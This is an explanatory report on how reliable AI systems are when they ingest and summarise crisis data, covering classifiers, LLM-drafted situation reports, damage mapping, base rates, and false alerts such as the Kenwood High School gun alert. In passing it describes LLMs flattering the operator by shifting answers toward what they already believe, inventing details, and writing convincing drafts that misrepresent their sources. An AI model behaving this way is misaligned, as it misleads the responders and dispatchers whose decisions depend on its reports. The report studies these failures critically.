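# Reliability of AI systems for data ingestion in civilian crisis response

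## How does AI turn crisis information into something people can act on?

AI systems for crisis response turn raw material such as social media posts, emergency calls, satellite images, river gauge readings and official warnings into something short enough for a person to use, such as a label, a point on a map, an alert or a written report. Emergency call centres, civil protection agencies and humanitarian organisations already use such systems or are trying them out. In the first step, called data ingestion, software collects the incoming material and converts it into a form a computer can process. The aim is situational awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) adopts a definition that calls this an "idealized state", which fits because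 nobody in charge of a flood response ever has complete information. What matters in practice is how much closer the software brings them to that state and what information is lost in the process.

### From text messages in Haiti to written reports

People did this work by hand before software did. After the earthquake of 12 January 2010 in Haiti, the emergency services had failed but most text messages still got through, so a group of volunteers opened a free number, 4636, for the public to send reports. Most messages were in Haitian Creole, which few of the responders could read. In *Crowdsourced translation for emergency response in Haiti*, Munro (2010) describes how Creole and French speakers in at least 49 countries translated each message, categorised it and marked its coordinates on a map. They processed more than 40,000 messages in six weeks, with a median turnaround of under ten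 minutes. Volunteers at Ushahidi, a mapping platform, then grouped the reports by place and worked with responders to identify incidents that a team could act on. This became the best-known early case of crisis mapping, which means gathering crisis reports and displaying them on a map in real time. Responders estimated that the service saved hundreds of lives. Munro, who helped run the effort, acknowledges that the organisers lacked the resources to study the quality of the data beyond quick checks.

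Volunteers alone cannot keep up with the volume of messages sent during a large crisis. Imran, Lykourentzou and colleagues (2013) report in *Engineering Crowdsourced Stream Processing Systems* that tweets peaked at 16,000 a minute during Hurricane Sandy. Their solution was AIDR (Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response), a free platform on which people label a small sample of messages and software learns from those labels to sort the rest. Imran, Castillo and colleagues (2014), in *AIDR*, tested it after an earthquake in Pakistan in September 2013, at the request of the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA). Volunteers took roughly six hours to label about 1,000 tweets as informative or uninformative, while at Sandy's peak that many arrived in under four seconds.

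The software reached an AUC of up to 80%, even though only about 200 of the labelled tweets were informative. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen informative message above a randomly chosen uninformative one, so guessing gives 50%. A score of 80% helps an analyst decide what to look at first, but it is far below what anyone would want before sending out a boat. *Twitter as a Lifeline* (2016) reports that OCHA nevertheless used the platform in several major disasters, including the Nepal earthquake and Typhoon Hagupit.

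Most recently, software has begun to write the report as well. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Asking one directly for a situation report, the short dated account on which decision-makers rely, works poorly because the model has no access to live or specialised data, may produce statements that nobody can verify, and gives the user little control over the structure. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) therefore splits the task into steps. The software groups documents by meaning, retrieves passages to answer specific questions, and then assembles the answers into a structured summary.

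### The kinds of AI involved

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, treats AI as an umbrella term, and the tools it covers have little in common. A classifier assigns an item to one of several categories that people chose in advance, as AIDR does. Computer vision models similarly classify pixels, outlining floodwater in a satellite image or marking a damaged roof in drone footage. A forecasting model uses past and present measurements to compute a future value, such as the height of a river at midnight.

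LLMs handle open-ended text. An agent is usually an LLM that can call other software. It might query a river gauge, look up an address, and open an incident record, using each result to choose the next call. SAPEA counts satellite image analysis and weather forecasting as established, and agents for decision support as experimental. It also excludes static rules from its definition of AI, so a gauge that sets off a siren at three metres does not qualify, because nothing in it learns.

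Classifiers and LLMs fail in different ways. The worst a classifier can do is mislabel a message, but an LLM can add a street that no source mentioned (hallucination) or shift its answer towards what the operator already believes (sycophancy).

### One flood report, six stages

In an invented example, a woman in a riverside town posts in Spanish, "The water is in the kitchen on Mill Street. My mother can't get down the stairs. We just drove in from Riverside and the bridge is shut." Her post goes through six stages before a dispatcher makes a decision: collection, cleaning and translation, classification, matching to a place and time, fusion with other sources, and summary.

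Her post first has to enter the system. An AIDR user starts a collection by entering keywords or a geographical area, and can add a language filter. *Behaviour in social media for floods and heat waves in disaster response* (2022) lists the terms its researchers used to gather 27,000 British tweets in November 2020, such as "UK flood", "London flood", "severe rainfall" and "flood warning". The Mill Street post contains nothing like these terms in either language, so a keyword search would miss it. A search by area would catch it if her phone attached a location.

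Cameras and gauges do not depend on anyone's choice of words. Honolulu's emergency managers plan to run machine learning on data from both to flag floods, with an official checking each conclusion, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Honolulu emergency managers want AI to help spot floods earlier* (2026). But sensor data are often only a proxy for what responders need to know. SAPEA points out that a satellite image can show the extent of a flood without showing how many people it has cut off from safe drinking water.

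Next the software cleans the stream, which means removing duplicates and chatter, and translates what is left. To find duplicates, a program can represent each text as a list of numbers, a vector, and compute the cosine similarity of two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two texts' vectors point the same way and falls as the texts diverge. *Clustering of Social Media Messages for Humanitarian Aid Response during Crisis* (2020) removed tweets whose similarity exceeded 0.85. This is sensible for reposts, but it would also merge tweets from two neighbours who independently wrote almost the same sentence, and an analyst would no longer know that there were two witnesses. In the same paper, paid annotators judged 482 of 1,208 sampled tweets informative, about 40%, so a relevance filter discards most incoming tweets. Any tweet it discards by mistake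 never reaches the later stages.

Translation also loses meaning. The volunteers in Haiti had to ask each other what "akwatab" meant (a tablet for purifying water), and they kept shared lists of regional slang. An English-speaking analyst who sees only a fluent machine translation cannot spot a mistranslated word.

A message's classification determines which team receives it. *Cross-Language Domain Adaptation for Classifying Crisis-Related Short Messages* (2016) uses a typical scheme: affected individuals, infrastructure and utilities, donations and volunteering, caution and advice, sympathy, and other useful information. The Mill Street post belongs in the first two categories. If the system allows only one label and chooses infrastructure because of the closed bridge, the post goes to the team responsible for roads. Such overlap is common. In a further sample of 1,010 tweets, the annotators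 for *Clustering of Social Media Messages* marked 781 as expressing a need and 470 as offering supplies, so at least 241 were marked as both.

A classifier can err in two directions. A false alarm is a report of an event that is not there; a miss is a failure to report one that is. Precision is the share of a system's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Suppose that software raises 50 rescue alerts, 35 of them real, while 70 households in fact need rescue. Its precision is 70% and its recall 50%. Researchers often combine the two into a single figure, F1:

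F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is about 0.58. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all categories, counting rare ones as much as common ones. The standard English-language test set, HumAID, has about 77,000 tweets from 19 disasters in ten categories. *HUMAID-NER* (2026) gives a macro-F1 of 0.70 to 0.75 for earlier systems based on transformers, the type of neural network behind LLMs. Classifiers usually attach a score to each label, and an agency can lower the score that triggers an alert to reduce misses, though this increases false alarms. The scores are well calibrated if they match how often the labels are right, so that labels scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

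Responders also need to know where to go. A label on the whole message does not mark which words name a place, a gap *HUMAID-NER* aims to fill. A post may also mention several places when only some are in trouble. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (2025) uses LLMs to pick out the impact and the location directly hit, which in the example means choosing Mill Street over Riverside for the rescue. The software must still match the name to coordinates, and the next town may have a Mill Street too. Software that relies on a map also cannot locate a place missing from it. In Haiti, a volunteer needed the position of Thomassin, an area missing from Google's map, and another volunteer supplied it because he knew the place "like my pocket". Time is also hard to establish, because the timestamp records when a post went up, and a copy posted three hours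 later carries a new one.

Fusion combines the post with the other sources, including the gauge, the camera, the forecast and the official warning. SAPEA rates AI as good at this, especially where datasets follow common standards, but a frightened person's post doesn't follow any. Suppose the gauge upstream shows the river within its banks. The post may be wrong, or a drain may have backed up on Mill Street. A single fused estimate of, say, 60% would hide this disagreement, which an experienced officer would want to investigate.

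In the last stage, an LLM condenses hundreds of such items into a page. "Flooding on Mill Street, residents affected, bridge closed" would be a fair summary, but it omits the woman who cannot get down the stairs. A report that looks complete but lacks operational essentials can misdirect scarce resources, according to *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which compares LLM-written situation reports with human-written ones.

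A person still makes the decision. Ramos's *Governing AI in emergency communications*, a police chief's account of American dispatch, describes a routine that has hardly changed since the 1980s: a dispatcher answers the call, enters the information, sets the priority and sends someone. The priority for the family on Mill Street will depend on whether one short sentence about the stairs is still intact after all six stages.

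### Who uses the output

Call centres are the users closest to the public. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, a figure that includes centres only considering it. The 740 professionals surveyed favoured starting with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. In Norfolk, Virginia, a conversational system handles over 40% of calls to the non-emergency line, according to WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*. The city's 911 manager offered no data showing that emergency response has become faster.

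Local and state emergency managers, one level up, run the response to a disaster. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025) found that American managers lack a common operating picture, a single up-to-date view that all agencies share. It proposed agents and standard protocols for connecting models to data as part of the remedy. Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes a simpler system that university engineers are building to filter and categorise disaster, weather and humanitarian reports. Most agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but experts who spoke to the magazine Grist believe that its use is already widespread. Grist's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* describes a county manager who asked a chatbot to draw a graphic of hurricane winds for his area, then published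 the result, which was meteorologically wrong.

At the European level, the main reader is the Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC), which monitors events around the clock and coordinates aid from EU and other participating states. According to the European Commission's *Emergency Response Coordination Centre*, countries activated the mechanism behind it 64 times in 2025. Poland Insight's *The EU Crisis Centre Intervenes Dozens of Times Each Year* describes how the centre's analysts monitor the media and produce maps and annotated satellite images. In an emergency, they also write a brief. According to DG ECHO, the Commission department that runs the centre, the brief contains an overview of the event, the hazards, the impact on people and infrastructure, the forecast, the needs and, where relevant, the European response. An LLM could draft every section of this brief, so the quality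 of LLM-written reports matters here.

The centre also coordinates with the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, which oversees the civilian missions that send police officers, judges and monitors abroad. These missions need similar reporting, but there is little public evidence on whether they use AI to produce it.

### Why crises are hard for these systems

Machine learning depends on past examples, and crises provide few. SAPEA distinguishes an emergency, which recurs often enough for professionals to prepare for it, from a crisis, which threatens the basic functioning of a society under deep uncertainty. Floods on a well-measured river are mostly emergencies, and models do best on these. In less familiar events, the data a model receives differ from the data it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. Imran, Lykourentzou and colleagues give the example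 of software trained on messages about the H1N1 influenza pandemic and then applied to MERS. People can catch MERS from camels, which the H1N1 messages would never have mentioned. The shift can even happen within one disaster. Early messages tend to contain warnings, while later ones cover damage, casualties and donations, so labels from the first day fit messages from the third day less well.

Agencies also learn late, and unevenly, whether their software was right. A crew that reaches a dry house discovers a false alarm within the hour, but a miss may be discovered only when someone finds the victim, and a post that the filter discarded may never be noticed. An agency that judges its software by the feedback it happens to receive will therefore count false alarms far more fully than misses. Some assessments can't be checked at all. Weather forecasters can compare a prediction with the weather,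 but SAPEA notes that no comparable ground truth exists for how vulnerable or resilient a community is.

Imran and colleagues found that labels from the current disaster give higher accuracy than labels from past ones, so AIDR recruits new volunteers to label data for each disaster. In Pakistan, those volunteers took six hours. In the first hours of a flood, when a rescue is most likely to succeed, such a system must either use labels from another flood or wait for new ones.

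## Which crisis tasks does AI do well, and which does it do badly?

AI does well on crisis tasks that recur often, produce plenty of data and have answers that people can check afterwards. It does badly when events are new, when the data mean little without local knowledge, or when the decision is a moral one. This is the main conclusion of SAPEA's December 2025 review, which the ERCC requested. According to the review, AI "excels at standardised, data-intensive tasks" of the kind that floods, wildfires and droughts produce. The strengths it lists include environmental monitoring, early warning, damage assessment from satellite images and the processing of social media.

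A small working group wrote the review in less than six months and chose not to score each technology's maturity. The group argued that a flood model that performs well in one river basin may fail in another where the hydrology, sensors or historical records differ. The review can therefore help an agency choose a task for AI, but choosing a system requires tests on data similar to the agency's own.

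### Forecasting hazards

SAPEA reports that AI weather models have outperformed the best conventional ones in forecasting global weather, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, "by up to 10 days". This presumably means forecasts up to ten days ahead, because a gain of ten days in warning time would be enormous. Conventional models divide the atmosphere into a grid and use the laws of physics to compute how air, heat and moisture move over time. AI models learn from decades of past weather which conditions tend to follow which, and apply this repeatedly to extend the forecast.

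Google, which develops several such models, claims that its three-day cyclone forecasts are as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models (Matias and Brandt, 2026, *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*). The other headline figures in the paper are for how far ahead the forecasts reach: up to seven days for river floods in around 150 countries, 24 hours for flash floods in cities and 15 days for cyclones. These figures don't measure how often the forecasts are right.

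These forecasts are in operational use, and Google says it works with official alert agencies in over 100 countries to deliver warnings to its users. Its river model also covers rivers without gauges, where warnings may be most useful but little data exists to check the forecasts afterwards. For flash floods, Google used its Gemini model to turn millions of public reports into a dataset of past events, which omits floods that nobody reported.

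SAPEA finds that AI forecasts work best for hazards that occur often and under similar conditions, and less well for rare ones. Distribution shift can also build up over years as climate change alters rainfall and people alter rivers. For example, a model trained on records from before a town built its levee may predict the river's current behavior poorly. SAPEA does report progress in predicting "grey swan" cyclones, which are rare but partly predictable, and suggests that this may carry over to other extreme weather.

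It also recommends combining AI models with conventional ones in an ensemble, because conventional models are often better at extrapolating to events unlike any in the record. Suppose two models forecast the peak of a flood, each with a typical (root mean square) error of 40 cm and no tendency to guess too high or too low. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is

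40 cm × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Averaging two models that each have a typical error of 40 cm reduces the error to about 28 cm if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but leaves it at 40 cm if they always make the same mistake (ρ = 1). Two AI models trained on the same records are likely to share mistakes, so an agency will usually gain more by pairing one of them with a physics-based model.

### Reading damage from above

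After an earthquake or a hurricane, responders need to know which buildings have collapsed. Computer vision software often uses one image of an area from before the disaster and one from after. It outlines each building in the earlier image, then grades the same spot in the later one on a scale such as intact, damaged or destroyed. SAPEA argues for this use because software can process satellite and drone images fast enough to assess infrastructure damage in near real time.

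Fast damage grading helps only if the grades are right, and images taken from above can miss damage. A building whose ground floor has collapsed under an intact roof can look unharmed. Overall accuracy can also overstate how well the software performs. If an earthquake destroys 50 of 1,000 buildings, software that marks every building as intact is 95% accurate but finds none of the 50. An agency should therefore ask a supplier for precision and recall on destroyed buildings alone, measured in a disaster that was not in the training data.

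Drone images are well suited to automatic detection of damage and victims, but SAPEA notes that civil protection teams still mostly look at the raw photographs and video themselves. Some LLMs now accept images and could also detect damage, though SAPEA says these methods need further testing and validation. Mapping the extent of a hazard is further along. Google says it maps the edges of active wildfires in 34 countries and shows them to the public on its maps, including during navigation.

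### Finding impacts and places in text

*Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* is a laboratory test of how well LLMs identify a disaster's impacts and which places mentioned in a post it hit. Two annotators labeled 1,461 English tweets from 19 disasters in 11 countries. The disasters had directly hit 1,831 of the 2,649 places mentioned in the tweets, so software that treated every place name as a disaster site would be wrong almost a third of the time.

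The annotators themselves did not always agree. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases where two people agree, and p_e is the share where they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.81 for places but 0.61 for impacts. When people disagree this much about what counts as an impact, no model is likely to score close to 1 at identifying impacts.

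The researchers compared two untuned versions of Llama, an openly available LLM, with 70 billion and 3 billion parameters (the values that a model learns in training). They then fine-tuned the smaller one by training it further on 997 of the tweets. They tested each model on 300 tweets.

| Model | Impacts: precision | Impacts: recall | Impacts: F1 | Places hit: precision | Places hit: recall | Places hit: F1 |
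|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, untuned | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3B, untuned | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped with impacts, where the small model outperformed one more than twenty times its size. For places, F1 barely moved, but the kind of error changed. Out of 100 places that a disaster hit, the untuned large model finds 89 and adds about 55 wrong ones, while the fine-tuned model finds 70 and adds about 21. An analyst drawing a map for the press might prefer the fine-tuned model, but a rescue service might well prefer the untuned one despite its lower precision, because a missed street could mean a death.

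In a harder test, the researchers simulated a new disaster by holding one disaster at a time out of the training data and then testing the model on it. F1 for places ranged from 0.77 for the 2018 wildfires in Greece down to 0.55 for the 2019 earthquake in Pakistan, where only half of the places mentioned in the tweets had been hit. Using more specialised training data, from other earthquakes alone, raised the Pakistan score for impacts from 0.83 to 0.86 but lowered the score for places to 0.49.

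Strict matching lowers the test scores by counting "Jatlaan" as an error when the right answer is "Jatlaan Canal", although a responder could use either. The choice of tweets raises the scores. The researchers kept only tweets that people had already sorted as reports of casualties, missing people or damaged infrastructure, so the models never had to deal with the irrelevant posts in a live stream. They also left out urgent requests for help, which they considered less informative for emergency response. This is odd, since a dispatcher needs requests like the Mill Street post.

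The LLMs sometimes added places or miscounted them, so a simple program checked each answer against the tweet, deleted any place the tweet did not contain and corrected the counts. In the related task of listing all places in a tweet, this raised the large model's precision from 0.66 to 0.78 without lowering recall. The check cannot catch places that the tweet mentions but the disaster did not affect.

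*Artificial Intelligence applied to disasters and crises management* (Galliano, Bitussi and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with similar extraction, in conditions close to daily work, at the European Crisis Management Laboratory, the European Commission team that compiles the ERCC's daily bulletin. Analysts write each bulletin item, GPT-4 extracts the losses and affected areas into a form, and the analysts check the form. For losses, such as deaths or destroyed buildings, GPT-4 reported nothing false but missed 16% (precision 1.00, recall 0.84). For affected areas, it missed nearly half, and a quarter of those it reported were wrong (precision 0.75, recall 0.54).

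These scores are less reliable than they appear. The study lists 1,361 loss records in its test set, but its reported hits and misses total 1,911. The analysts often missed places named in the text, so some of the model's places that were marked as false were probably right. The reference records also appear to have started as the model's own drafts, in which case any error an analyst overlooked would count as correct.

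Scoring can be hard, as with an item about wildfires in Chile. The text mentions a school in Puerto Montt used as a shelter, and then three injured people. The analysts recorded the injuries under Puerto Montt, while the model gave them no location, which is arguably the more careful reading.

### Translation

In the same laboratory, an LLM translated foreign news articles into English as it summarised them. Another tool read and translated the labels on foreign-language maps, showing the English when an analyst hovered over one. The analysts said the translation features were extremely valuable because they could judge much faster whether an item deserved attention. The study does not include a score for the accuracy of the translations.

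Accuracy matters more for some uses than others. An analyst sorting news has a link to the original, so a poor translation may waste only a few minutes, but a resident who receives a translated warning usually has nothing to compare it with.

Levantino and Stroppa (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in the European Union’s Civilian Common Security and Defence*, cite an Estonian project that uses AI to deliver official alerts in each recipient's preferred language, which it infers from mobile operators' data. They report that calls to national emergency numbers fell as a result. The drop is encouraging, but it does not show that the translations were accurate, because someone who mistook an alert for an all-clear would not call either. A better test would be to ask native speakers, including speakers of local dialects, what they would do after reading the message.

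### Drafting reports from retrieved documents

The Commission laboratory's largest experiment tested drafting from January 2023 to July 2024, mainly with GPT-3.5, which newer models have since overtaken. One Commission system collected articles from the web, and another filtered them by topic and by the sources the analysts trusted. The LLM then summarized each article in at most 500 words and gave it a short title. Every morning, the analysts found the previous day's summaries in Microsoft Teams, their usual office software, each with a link to the original.

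They could also question a chatbot, which searched the stored material and wrote answers with citations. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, is a form of grounding, which means giving a model source documents or live data and requiring it to base its answer on them.

The main gain was that the analysts, who had been scanning about six sources a day, soon added around twelve more. They were positive overall, though several found a general in-house chatbot more useful than the grounded one, which had too little material to draw on. Many also wanted a stricter filter, because the wider search risked giving them too much news to read. Galliano and colleagues chose to rely on user experience instead of figures, and the users were analysts in the developers' own laboratory, so this is weak evidence that the drafts were good.

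Even with grounding, the system can carry mistakes forward. It stores what the LLM extracts from each article and uses it as background for later answers, so an error in one summary can be used as evidence days later unless someone checks it against the linked article.

Galliano and colleagues warn that the model's text is convincing even when it misrepresents the source, and that the same input can produce different outputs. They want a subject expert to validate what the model extracts, but concede that proofreading every text in full would cancel out the benefit. Whether AI drafting saves time overall depends on how many errors the drafts contain and how quickly an analyst can find them, neither of which the study measured.

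iMMAP, a humanitarian organisation, has built a system meant to make a draft's weak points easier to see. Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner (2026), in *From Data to Decisions*, describe an AI Situation Room built around an agent called AISHA. It searches a range of sources, organises and cross-checks the evidence, and generates alternative interpretations. It also assigns confidence levels and sets out the assumptions and uncertainties, while human analysts step in at critical stages.

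On Mill Street, such a system might give both explanations, the river and the drain. A dispatcher could then ask a question that would decide between them, such as whether the water is coming in from the street or up through the floor.

Pizzini and colleagues, who all work for iMMAP, say that pilots in disaster and crisis settings reduced cognitive overload and made analysts' judgements easier to trace, but they give no figures. They also call AISHA a "superforecaster", a word that usually refers to people with a proven record of accurate predictions. AISHA still needs a published record to justify the term.

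### Proposals for the EU's civilian missions

In a paper for the European Union Training Initiative (EUTI), which trains mission staff, Levantino and Stroppa describe how the EU's 13 civilian missions abroad might use AI. During planning, AI could look for signs of rising tension, simulate the consequences of different responses and match staff to posts. Missions that monitor ceasefire lines, as in Georgia and Armenia, could combine data from drones, satellites, sensors and open sources to spot unusual movements. Staff could use live translation to talk to local people, and missions that assist with border management could help introduce automated cargo screening.

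In a similar prototype, the Commission's laboratory used its LLM to process the news headlines that the EU's diplomatic service circulates each day, sorting them by country, location, type of violence and number of deaths.

Much of the support for these proposals comes from disaster response, including the use of AI to filter and map reports after the 2015 earthquake in Nepal. Disaster response is an imperfect comparison for ceasefire monitoring because the parties to a ceasefire may have good reasons to conceal their movements or plant false reports. Levantino and Stroppa acknowledge that such systems are open to manipulation and disinformation. Missions also work where institutions are weak and reliable data are scarce, and a model trained on data from one region may be inaccurate in another.

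Levantino and Stroppa suggest that missions advising on institutional reform could use AI to detect signs of corruption, but they warn that a false alarm could lead to someone being unjustly targeted. The EU's AI Act may also impose strict duties on some of the border uses they discuss, such as biometric identification, or even ban them. They present their paper as exploratory and report no measurements, so their proposals still need testing.

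### Where SAPEA advises against AI

SAPEA's review lists moral decisions first in its section "Where not to use AI". A coordinator with one helicopter and two stranded villages has to weigh lives and fairness, and SAPEA argues that such values are too abstract for software to represent adequately. It also doubts that AI has any mandate to make these choices. SAPEA borrows the engineering concept of an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a system may run, and adds a moral boundary, so that an agency also names the tasks that software could perform but should not.

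In practice, analysis and moral choice are harder to separate than this suggests. People who choose the fine-tuned Llama model over the untuned one accept more missed places in return for fewer false ones, and they may see this as a purely technical decision.

The section also advises caution where local context matters, and the review gives an example from Burkina Faso. Researchers used the same datasets to rank the country's communes by social vulnerability in two ways. One was INFORM, an established index that combines indicators experts selected on the basis of theory. The other was principal component analysis, which derives the relationships between indicators from statistical patterns in the data. Many of the communes ranked most vulnerable by INFORM were ranked least vulnerable by the statistical method, and vice versa. No measurement can settle which ranking is right, but an aid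 agency's choice between them would change where it sends supplies.

AI should also be avoided in new kinds of crisis, since it has no data on them to learn from. The people in charge may also have to recognise that they have misunderstood the problem and start again, which SAPEA considers beyond current AI. SAPEA would also leave trust-building to people, because European states need diplomacy to persuade each other to share aircraft and rescue teams while each worries about its own emergencies.

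There is less evidence to support this advice for LLMs than for forecasting. SAPEA describes the literature on LLMs in crises as sparse and relies on findings from other fields, including findings on hallucination. It also found no evidence on how much human control different crisis applications need.

### What agencies actually use

The AIDE Initiative's *AI for Disasters and Emergencies* (2026) counts 1,179 AI-enabled products on sale from 717 companies, covering 45 areas of emergency management. The Markle Foundation leads the American initiative with Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, and the research organisation RAND, which surveyed the market. The count does not show how many agencies use the products or how many of the products work, and the initiative describes a "clear adoption gap".

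Aspen Digital's *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (2026) draws on the experience of emergency managers and finds that they use both conventional and AI-supported methods and are both optimistic and sceptical about AI. According to the trade outlet StateScoop, the initiative's reports identify governance, procurement and staff skills as bigger obstacles than a lack of technology. The Markle Foundation (2026) lists an education programme, a playbook and pilot projects among the next steps.

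The obstacles may be technical as well as administrative. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) calls for funding to answer several open research questions, including whether LLMs can effectively support emergency management tasks at all. An agency that buys an LLM tool today should therefore expect to do some of that research itself, by recording what the tool gets wrong.

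## How can accurate detectors and many sources still produce a wrong alert?

Most alerts from an accurate detector can still be false if the event it looks for is rare enough. Extra sources help only when they can be wrong independently, so three reports based on the same post provide no more evidence than the post itself. Both problems follow from basic probability, and both contributed to recent false alerts. In October 2025, armed police detained four students in Maryland after school security software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Six weeks later, people around San Francisco received phone alerts about a Nevada earthquake that never happened.

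### Rare events

Suppose that software screens 10,000 items, such as camera images or messages, and that 10 of them show a real emergency. The base rate, meaning how common the event is among everything examined, is then 0.1%. The software finds 95% of the real emergencies and wrongly flags only 1% of the other items. On average it raises

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alerts

9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 false alerts

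Its precision is therefore 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9), or about 9%. Although the software appears excellent, we should expect about ten out of every eleven alerts to be false.

The same software is far more precise when emergencies make up a larger share of the data. At the height of a flood, perhaps 1,000 of the 10,000 items are real emergencies, and the software then raises 950 true alerts and 90 false ones, a precision of 91%. On a test set made up half of emergencies, its precision would be 99%. An agency therefore cannot expect the precision from a supplier's test, or from last year's flood, on an ordinary day. If the items are similar, it can reuse the 95% detection rate and the 1% false-positive rate to recalculate precision with its own base rate. For even half of the alerts to be true at a base rate of 0.1%, the software would have to flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless items instead of 1%.

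False alerts can far outnumber real detections, as they do in Baltimore's city high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that 27 of the schools use Evolv's AI scanners to check 14,000 entries every morning. About 30% set off an alert, or roughly 4,200 a day, nearly all for laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year, and in the next they had found one BB gun by the time officials reported to the city council. A false-alert rate of 30% is poor, but even a rate of 1% would mean 140 false alerts a morning.

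School officials think the scanners deter students from bringing weapons. That would explain a count of zero, but the count would also be zero if no student had meant to bring a weapon or if the scanners had missed the ones brought in. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has alleged that Evolv scanners missed weapons in several schools.

### The false gun alert at Kenwood High School

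The neighbouring school district, Baltimore County, uses software from another company, Omnilert, to look for guns in images from its existing security cameras. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software flagged a 16-year-old waiting outside Kenwood High School after football practice.

The timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police liaison had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officers arrived at 7:23, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon. They drew their guns on the students and found a bag of crisps.

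The first failure was in classification. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports that Maryland's Inspector General for Education found the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. An Omnilert spokesperson instead blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. After the software flagged the image, Omnilert's staff looked at it and forwarded it, so the first human check failed too.

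The district's check worked within two minutes, but the delivery of the correction then failed. Fifteen people had received the alert, although only the central safety office was supposed to act on it. The principal opened it from a text message, enlarged the video image, and later told investigators of having noticed the cancellation only after talking with the police. The investigators thought that zooming in on a phone screen could make a user overlook the cancellation message. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that the students, who sued in November 2026, instead allege that the principal overrode the cancellation. No court has ruled on this allegation yet.

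Such an incident was likely sooner or later because of the base rate. The district has more than 7,000 cameras, and guns rarely appear in front of them. It has received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and the Inspector General found that fewer than 1% required police. The students' lawyer claims there are 12 false alarms a day. If he is right, each camera raises a false alarm only about once in 19 months on average.

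The students also say in their complaint that the alert had a 90% confidence rating, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. Because so few alerts are serious enough for the police, it would be rash to read such a rating as a 90% chance of a gun.

### Combining several reports

More evidence is the natural remedy for a weak alert, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each new report should change an estimate. It is simplest in terms of odds. An event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so a probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98. The rule is

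odds after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving the report if the event is real, divided by the probability of receiving it if the event is not real. For the software that screened 10,000 items, it is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. This is strong evidence, but the odds before the report were only 10 to 9,990. Multiplying them by 95 gives odds of about 0.095, which is a probability of about 9%, as before.

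Now suppose that a duty officer gives a flood on Mill Street a probability of 2%. Three reports arrive, each five times likelier if the flood is real, and the people who sent them observed it separately. The officer can multiply by five three times:

(2 / 98) × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 2.55

Odds of 2.55 correspond to a probability of 2.55 / 3.55, or about 72%. But if all three messages repeat one person's post, only the first adds evidence of the flood, so the odds are (2 / 98) × 5 ≈ 0.10 and the probability is about 9%. Software that still multiplies by 5 three times will display 72%, and an agency that sends a crew whenever the figure passes 50% will send one based on a single post.

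Many real sources lie between these extremes. Two neighbours may both have seen the water but also have talked to each other before they called. For measurements with normally distributed errors of equal size and a correlation of ρ between them, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a formula for how many independent sources k dependent ones are worth:

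k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Three sources with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones. Applied to Mill Street, this would raise the officer's 2% to about 19%. A hundred such sources are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. After the first few witnesses who share a viewpoint, an officer learns more from one call to somebody on another street than from fifty more posts from the same viewpoint.

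### The earthquake that did not happen

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, the earthquake early warning system ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. People some 180 miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area received phone alerts telling them to drop, cover and hold on. Several law enforcement agencies near the supposed epicentre reported no shaking, according to Coast FM's *'Drop and cover' earthquake alert turns out to be false alarm* (2025). The US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs ShakeAlert, cancelled the alert. A USGS geophysicist told Reuters, in a report carried by the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, that he knew of no earlier false alert like it. In its previous errors, the system had exaggerated real earthquakes.

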